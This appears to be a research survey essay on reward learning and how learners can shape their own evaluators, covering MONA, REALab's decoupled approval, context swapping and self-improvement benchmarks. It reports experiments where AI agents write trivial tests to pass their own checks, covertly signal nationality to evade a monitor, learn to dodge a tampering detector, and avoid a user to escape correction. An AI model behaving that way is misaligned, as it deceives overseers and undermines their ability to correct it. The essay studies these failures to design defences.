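Suppose the better answer is ahead by 1. Someone with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, and someone with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time. The information one label gives about the gap is proportional to β²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of picking the better answer, so the second person's label gives about seven times as much as the first's. The method picks the pairs of question and person that shrink the range of plausible reward models fastest. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) reports that, in a simulated recommendation task, a learner that chose its teachers earned more reward than one with randomly chosen teachers.

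In this model, the choice of judge can't reverse the verdict. Since β is never negative, no judge is more likely to pick the worse answer than the better one, and a better judge only brings the learner to the shared values r₁ and r₂ sooner. Alice and Bob don't fit the model, because they disagree about what is unsafe. If a collector used the model anyway and estimated each person's β from past answers, someone who consistently held a minority view would look unreliable. The collector would then stop asking them, and so could exclude a minority even if it selected people only for accuracy.

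*Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (van der Meer, Falk and colleagues, 2024) has the opposite aim, which is to train a model that also represents minorities. One of its rules finds the rarest label so far and selects whoever has given it most often. If that label is "unsafe", the rule picks the strictest judges, much as a collector steering upwards would if workloads weren't fixed.

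They also tested their rules on DICES. The best rule needed 38% fewer judgments than training on the full set, but picking annotators at random needed 37% fewer, so nearly all of the reduction came from not asking every annotator about every conversation. A rule that favoured the most unusual annotators improved the model's fit to the tenth of annotators it served worst, but worsened its fit to the overall spread of opinion. This rule exaggerated minority views, and late in training the labels it collected showed about the right amount of disagreement on only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% under random choice.

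### Objective, effect or rules?

Swapping the names "safe" and "unsafe" shows how these objectives differ. A learner looking for information would still ask the same people, because its measures treat a 30% chance and a 70% chance alike. Van der Meer and colleagues' rule for rare labels would also choose the same people. The gerrymandering collector would switch to the opposite assignment, because its objective depends on which way the answers go.

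This makes the objective a good guide to what a collector is doing, though it does little to guarantee the result. Both the rule that exaggerated minorities and the one that could silence them pass the test. An outsider also may not know the objective.

The effect is easier to observe, but chance can produce it too, as when two blind assignments led to 0% and 31% of conversations being flagged. A steered scorer can also look better than a blind one. In the second split, two blind assignments produced scorers that flagged none of the conversations most people had judged unsafe, while the steered scorer flagged 15% of them and fewer than 3% of the safe ones.

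The collector broke no rules. The rules fixed how much each person contributed but not what each person judged. Whether the collector changed the standard depends on how the standard is defined, which the rules don't settle. If it is the average judgment that all members would give after seeing everything, the collector left the standard unchanged but distorted the measurement of it. If it is whatever the chosen judges decide, the collector chose the standard. In their survey of learning from human feedback, Liu, Shi and Sun treat the same issue as a statistical question of whether the target should be an average, a subgroup's view, each person's own view or some compromise.

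The objective seems the best of the three for classification. If a collector's score depends on judges' answers and it picks judges for the answers they will give, it is shaping its evaluator even if nobody lies. The rules are more useful for supervision, because an outsider can inspect how a collector makes assignments and what it knew when it made them. Liu, Guo and Conitzer recommend that audits record both, along with participation counts.

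### Preferences that people don't notice losing

All of this assumes that Alice has a view about the health answer before anyone asks her. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, questions that assumption with a *choice-blindness* experiment, in which the experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice after they make it. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the experimenter used the next page to present the rejected response as their choice and ask them to justify it.

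In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants raised no objection in their written justifications. One participant had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant saw the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how often people missed the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the justification explicitly mentioned it, and nine people who never objected described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Some justifications also fitted the response the person had really chosen, as if part of the original judgment had survived. Wu replies that noticing a swap without mentioning it makes no difference to training, because the platform would still record the wrong label. But ordinary platforms don't swap people's answers. The swap also came after the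 choice, so the study shows that people will defend a judgment they didn't make, but it doesn't show that their first judgment was arbitrary.

Wu also found that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This figure bears more directly on how firm such judgments are, but it still measures disagreement between people, who could each have a firm view.

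Earlier experiments that Wu cites suggest that people are more likely to notice a swap when they hold a stronger view. They noticed 13% of swaps when choosing between faces, but 33% to 50% when the swap reversed their answers to moral questions. People's later choices between faces also followed the false feedback, and reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

Replacing people with language models doesn't provide a firmer standard. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected, and nine almost never accepted the claim. But when a user pressed the models to reconsider, the median model gave up its choice 91% of the time.

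### If asking helps to form the answer

Survey researchers call an answer a *non-attitude* when the person giving it has no stable view. Non-attitudes change from one occasion to the next and don't predict what people do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to the ratings used to train language models. For example, an annotator comparing two generic greetings may have no preference but must still pick one.

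When an evaluator's answer depends on the wording or order of the questions, it is unclear what the evaluator's standard is. The definition of uninfluenceable learning assumes that each possible world settles what each person would answer if asked, so each world has to contain a separate answer for every way of asking. A learner that picks the wording then picks among those answers, even though it asks only one person, just as the child picks an answer by picking which parent to ask.

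The same paper also gives the main reply, that many judgments probably do rest on stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better. The road-video experiment supports this. If people had made up their ratings on the spot, the collector couldn't have used their histories to decide whom to ask about which video. Steering by choice of judge depends on people having lasting disagreements, whereas steering by choice of wording should work best where people have no settled view. Active learners that look for close comparisons may therefore run into steering by wording more often, because people are least likely to have a firm preference in those cases.

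A learner might try to avoid influencing people by only watching what they do. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that watching alone has limits. They model a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. Suppose one option succeeds 40% of the time, but the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user then sees a 70% success rate and behaves exactly like someone who judges every outcome correctly and whose option succeeds 70% of the time, so a learner cannot tell the two apart from their choices, however many it observes.

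A learner can intervene to reveal confirmation bias, in which the user discounts failures of an option they already trust. The learner makes that option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that this works for idealised users, but the test teaches the unbiased user something false about an option that may have been good.

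## Which designs keep exploration and remove the gain from shaping the evaluator?

A learner that lends to people, talks with them or asks them questions will influence them to some extent. Removing that influence would often remove the learner's source of information too, so several designs allow the influence but try to stop it from raising the learner's score. Knowing whether a design works requires a way to tell when a running system's score has risen because of this influence.

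### Rescoring with an untouched evaluator

A fairly simple test is to score the learner's outputs again with an evaluator it has never influenced. Write y₀ for the learner's old outputs and y₁ for its new ones, S₀ for the untouched evaluator's scores and S₁ for the current evaluator's. Then

S₁(y₁) − S₀(y₀) = [S₀(y₁) − S₀(y₀)] + [S₁(y₁) − S₀(y₁)].

The left side is the recorded improvement. The first bracket is the improvement measured by the unchanged evaluator, and the second is the amount added by changing the evaluator.

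The lender's recorded defaults fell from 8 to 4 after it renewed four overdue loans. On the original terms there were 8 defaults in each year, so the first bracket is zero and the renewals account for the whole improvement. If the lender had learned to pick better borrowers instead, the second bracket would be zero.

A preserved copy of the evaluator has the same weaknesses as the original, so it can't detect when a learner exploits them. Detecting this requires a fresh evaluator that applies the same standard with different questions or judges and has never given the learner feedback.

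| Gain under a preserved copy | Gain under a fresh evaluator | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | Survives | The learner improved |
| Survives | Vanishes | The learner exploited the old evaluator's weaknesses or overfitted to its quirks |
| Vanishes | Vanishes | The evaluator changed in the learner's favour |
| Vanishes | Survives | The old standard missed something that the learner now does well |

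*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which rescoring gave a clear result. A language model first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and got a reward for passing its own tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the first model to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. Its recorded score rose, but its code did badly on high-quality tests it had not helped write.

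This is a laboratory case of evaluator shaping, because the model raised its score by changing the test of its own code. The researchers had made this easy, though, by having the model write the tests.

### What rescoring misses

Nobody can save a copy of a person from before a learner influenced them. People who have never used a chatbot can stand in for its users, but the two groups may differ for other reasons unless chatbot use was assigned at random. A lender can use randomly approved loans as a sample unaffected by the learner's choices, but this leads to more defaults.

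An evaluator that the learner can't influence can also be expensive. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that runs a trading firm and finds a way to inflate the firm's profit calculation. Selling everything for cash would expose the error, since a firm that believes it owns $1 million in assets might raise only $10. But selling everything regularly would cost too much, so the firm may lose a great deal before anyone checks.

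Keeping the evaluator fixed doesn't keep the cases fixed, so rescoring can't detect steering without a record of how people behaved earlier.

A learner can also get the right answers in a forbidden way. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

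With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal an applicant's nationality covertly through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and more critically for an English one. Its decisions matched the correct answers more often than should have been possible without using nationality, so rescoring them against those answers would still have shown the gain. The researchers detected the signalling by switching only the nationality on each application, which made the model's score fall sharply.

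Rescoring also doesn't show whether an agent interfered with its feedback on purpose. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that merely fails to protect it. They recommend comparing the agent with a baseline, since some interference happens by accident.

### Judging plans by today's standard

Some designs build the comparison with an earlier standard into the learner. Everitt and colleagues describe *current-reward-function optimisation*, in which a learner predicts the results of each plan and scores them with the reward function it has now. Write Θₜ for the reward function's settings at time t and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for the reward it gives to the state of the world Sₜ. At time k, an ordinary learner maximises

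R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …,

which it can raise by changing the later settings. The redesigned learner maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …,

where Θₖ is already in the past. Lending software of this kind would gain nothing by persuading head office to relax its definition of default, because it would judge next year's loans by today's definition.

Whether people can still correct the learner depends on how it plans for changes to its reward function. In Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds, the reward function wrongly favours rocks until the agent visits the user, who corrects it. If the agent expects its later moves to follow whatever reward function it has by then, it avoids the user, because a correction would stop it from collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though it will always follow its present reward function, a correction makes no difference to its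 plans, and it neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares that change the settings.

The second kind of agent accepts correction but doesn't prepare for it. If its goal changes, it may have to remove rocks it pushed into the goal area, or it may be stuck where it can't achieve the new goal. It also has no reason to visit the user to find out whether its goal is wrong. It can still explore the world, but seeking information about its goal requires a different design, such as one that treats people's feedback as evidence about a goal it can't influence.

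Everitt and colleagues support the design with causal diagrams, under assumptions that may fail in practice. One assumption is that the reward function affects only the reward. If other people can see the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

### Approval for an action the agent didn't take

*Decoupled approval* breaks the link between tampering and the feedback that would reinforce it. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks its supervisor how good the other would be, and trains the policy only on the answer.

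Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the supervisor gives at that step. In ordinary training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. If the feedback is decoupled and the agent tampers half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the score of whichever action the agent asks about. Working then scores 6 on average and tampering scores 5, so training favours work. The gap stays at 1 however often the agent tampers.

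This depends on tampering raising every action's score equally. Suppose instead that tampering persuades the supervisor to approve of it, and so adds 10 only to the scores the supervisor gives when asked about tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, tampering scores 5 and working scores 1, so training favours tampering. If it tampers less than 10% of the time, tampering scores less than 1 and training still favours work.

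In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) consider the assumption of equal effects too strong for many real settings. They suspect the method can still work when actions that promote themselves are rare enough, as in the last example, but leave the proof to future work.

The researchers tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the agent's feedback, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. Its true score depends only on the apples. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback shown by the blocks was ever wrong by more than 10.

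| Training method | Episodes with tampering | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate must have been accidental. Decoupled approval matched that rate and lost little of the score. With a different training algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

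The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that had trained against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. An untouched evaluator can lose its value in the same way if developers use its scores for training.

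The main drawback of decoupled approval is that a supervisor has to judge actions that never happen and accurately predict their long-term effects. In the experiment, the supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from the true scores. Uesato and colleagues trained their agents for about 100 million steps, far more than any person could supervise.

### Rotating learners between environments

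Population-based training can select a learner that gives up points now to improve its own later circumstances. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this with *context swapping*. They ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy at every step, so that each learner's actions would affect another learner's later circumstances instead of its own.

Their game with cooperation and defection shows how swapping changes the scores. Without swapping, steady cooperators earn 0 per move and steady defectors −0.5, so selection favours cooperation. With swapping, each agent inherits a random agent's last move. If half the agents cooperate and half defect, cooperators then average −0.5 and defectors 0, so selection favours defection, as the designers intended.

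Swapping largely worked in the two small tests, but it worked less well when populations were small and selection was frequent. With ten learners and selection after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping failed in the simulated news site, possibly because every recommendation there changes the users. If all the recommenders push their users in a similar direction, each will find a similar audience after a swap. Swapping can stop a recommender from gaining an advantage over its rivals by changing its own users, but it doesn't stop the users from changing. It also needs separate groups of users who don't influence each other, which might be hard to arrange on a real news site.

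### Short horizons with foresight from people

In REALab, the agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered far less than the ordinary agent, even without decoupling. They maximised only the approval of their next action, so they had no reason to look for the blocks. They collected apples until they came across a block, and then moved it.

Farquhar and colleagues use a similarly short horizon in MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning judges an action by

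its immediate reward + the rewards that follow later.

MONA replaces the second term, so that an action's value is

its immediate reward + an overseer's prediction of how useful it will be.

In the programming experiment, ordinary training reinforced trivial tests because they made the next step easier. Under MONA, the test-writing step got credit only for the other model's rating of the tests. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on the high-quality ones. Both models tried trivial tests during training, but only ordinary training made them a habit, so MONA removed the gain from writing them without stopping exploration.

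However, some useful exploration would need extra support. Suppose a trial loan loses $100 on average but produces information worth $150 to next year's decisions. A learner with a short horizon will make the loan only if the overseer recognises the value of the information and adds enough approval to cover the loss.

The overseer's prediction also has to be independent of what the learner actually achieves. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of a model make the final decision, and used the result as approval for the rewritten application. The learner again hid nationality in the application's tone, and the copy responded to it, so freezing the copy did not stop the learner from exploiting it.

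MONA can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. The programming model could still write code that recognises each expected test and returns the right answer, and a chatbot could still flatter a user within a single reply. The learner still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

Short horizons also rule out good plans that people wouldn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, played against Lee Sedol. It baffled experts during the match but later proved brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. In January 2025, they considered this loss too great for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

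*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) looks at the practical difficulty that a real overseer's predictions will be imperfect. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid game, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score with two. In the original researchers' data, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with a perfect overseer led to no cheating and to the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

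Heath replaced the perfect overseer with models that had learned to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best version also produced no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and an agent that hardly ever completes the task has little opportunity to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would be safe with full training.

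### Learners that choose their own updates

An AI agent that improves itself can propose a change, test it on a benchmark and keep it if the score rises. If it uses the same benchmark every time, some changes will raise the score by luck, and later proposals will build on them. Sun, Zeng and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026). In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classified forest cover. The benchmark had 2,000 cases, and the researchers set aside another 50,000 that no method used.

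The simplest rule accepted the change with the largest gain on the benchmark. Over 30 runs it accepted about 390 changes, 75 of which did not improve results on the untouched cases. By the end, the average improvement was about 7.5 percentage points on the benchmark and 7.0 on the untouched cases. Rescoring therefore confirmed about 94% of the gain, and since the benchmark hadn't changed, the rest was overfitting.

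In Sun and colleagues' own method, the agent learns only whether a change was accepted, never the scores. The evidence required for acceptance is also high enough to account for every sequence of earlier decisions that could have produced the current proposals. By round 200, with three earlier acceptances and eight candidates per round, there are about 660 million such sequences. The method accepted an average of 3.2 changes per run, none of them false, and still gained 7.02 points.

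The drawback is that later improvements have to be larger to be reliably detected. Suppose the old and new systems disagree on 5% of cases, and the developers accept a 5% chance of making any false promotion. By Sun and colleagues' formula, an improvement would have to be about 1.9 points in the first round and about 4.5 points in round 200, after three acceptances. A benchmark of 10,000 cases would reduce the round-200 figure to about 2 points.

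A simpler correction that ignored how proposals adapt to earlier results also accepted no false changes, so the experiment doesn't show that this adaptation was a serious problem. But the simpler correction found only 2.35 points of improvement with 2,000 cases. It spreads its allowance for error evenly over all the rounds, while Sun and colleagues' method allows more error in the early rounds, when large improvements are probably easier to find.

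A learner that writes its own training data also needs something outside itself to check the data against. In *Can Recommender Systems Teach Themselves?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recommender generated shopping histories and trained its successor on both these and real ones. It built each history by extending part of a real customer's record, one product at a time. After each addition, a quality check tested whether the recommender still ranked at least one of the customer's other real purchases highly. If it didn't, the history ended there.

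The researchers tested each version on real purchases they had held back. The table gives the share of customers whose held-back purchase was among the recommender's top ten suggestions for sports products.

| Training | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 4.74% | 4.74% |
| After round 1 | 4.72% | 5.12% |
| After round 2 | 3.84% | 5.17% |
| After round 3 | 2.10% | 5.28% |

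Accuracy fell by more than half in three rounds without the check. With the check, it rose, mostly in the first round.

The best results came from drawing about half of the candidate products from the customer's own history and half from the whole catalogue. Zhang and colleagues call this exploration, but no customer saw or responded to the invented sequences. The system recombined information it already had, as self-training does with refused loan applicants. The real purchases may also reflect what an earlier recommender displayed, and the check can't correct that bias.

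### Correcting a standard without rewarding the learner

The main objection to leaving the standard untouched is that its mistakes remain. A lender may discover that its definition of default penalises people who pay late after an illness but always recover. People who grade AI answers often find faults they hadn't thought to look for. A learner that is always right by the original standard may be getting better at the wrong thing. An agent that tries to preserve its standard, like the one that avoids the user on the grid, makes the problem worse.

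But people can change a standard without letting the learner gain from the change. The lender could do it like this:

1. In January, head office sets the definition of default for all loans made that year.
2. In December, reviewers who haven't worked with the software examine a random sample of accounts, including renewed loans.
3. They can change the definition for the following year's loans, but this year's loans keep the definition they started with.

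The software then can't bring a favourable review forward or delay an unfavourable one. It also can't choose which accounts the reviewers see, and this restriction serves the same purpose as reserving some assignments by a blind rule. If its training counts only the current year's score, it gains nothing from a more lenient definition next year.

Some influence remains, because the software's decisions still affect the borrowers whose accounts the reviewers read. If the bank tries several versions of the software and keeps the one that scores best over five years, it may also select a version whose behaviour happens to make reviewers lenient. Population-based training produced the same kind of problem in learners that each optimized only their immediate score. The bank could reduce the risk by comparing all the versions under one definition.

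A yearly schedule also delays corrections. Mistakes that are found at random times wait six months on average for the next review. For serious mistakes, head office needs the power to stop the software immediately. The software could then gain by avoiding a stop, unless its training ignores how stopping affects its later score. Everitt and colleagues trace their agent that ignores future changes to its reward function to Orseau and Armstrong's earlier work on the problem of agents avoiding being stopped.

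The REALab, MONA and benchmark experiments each kept one standard throughout, so they don't show how well scheduled revisions would work. Sun and colleagues leave periodically refreshed evaluation sets to future work. New cases drawn from the same population would restore an overused benchmark, but they wouldn't correct a bad definition of success.

The learner may also have the best evidence that the standard is wrong. The lender's renewals could show that many late payers recover within six months, and reviewers should be able to see those records. Head office can let the software report them without linking its score to the resulting decision, but would also have to reward accurate reporting separately, because otherwise the software gains nothing by collecting the evidence.
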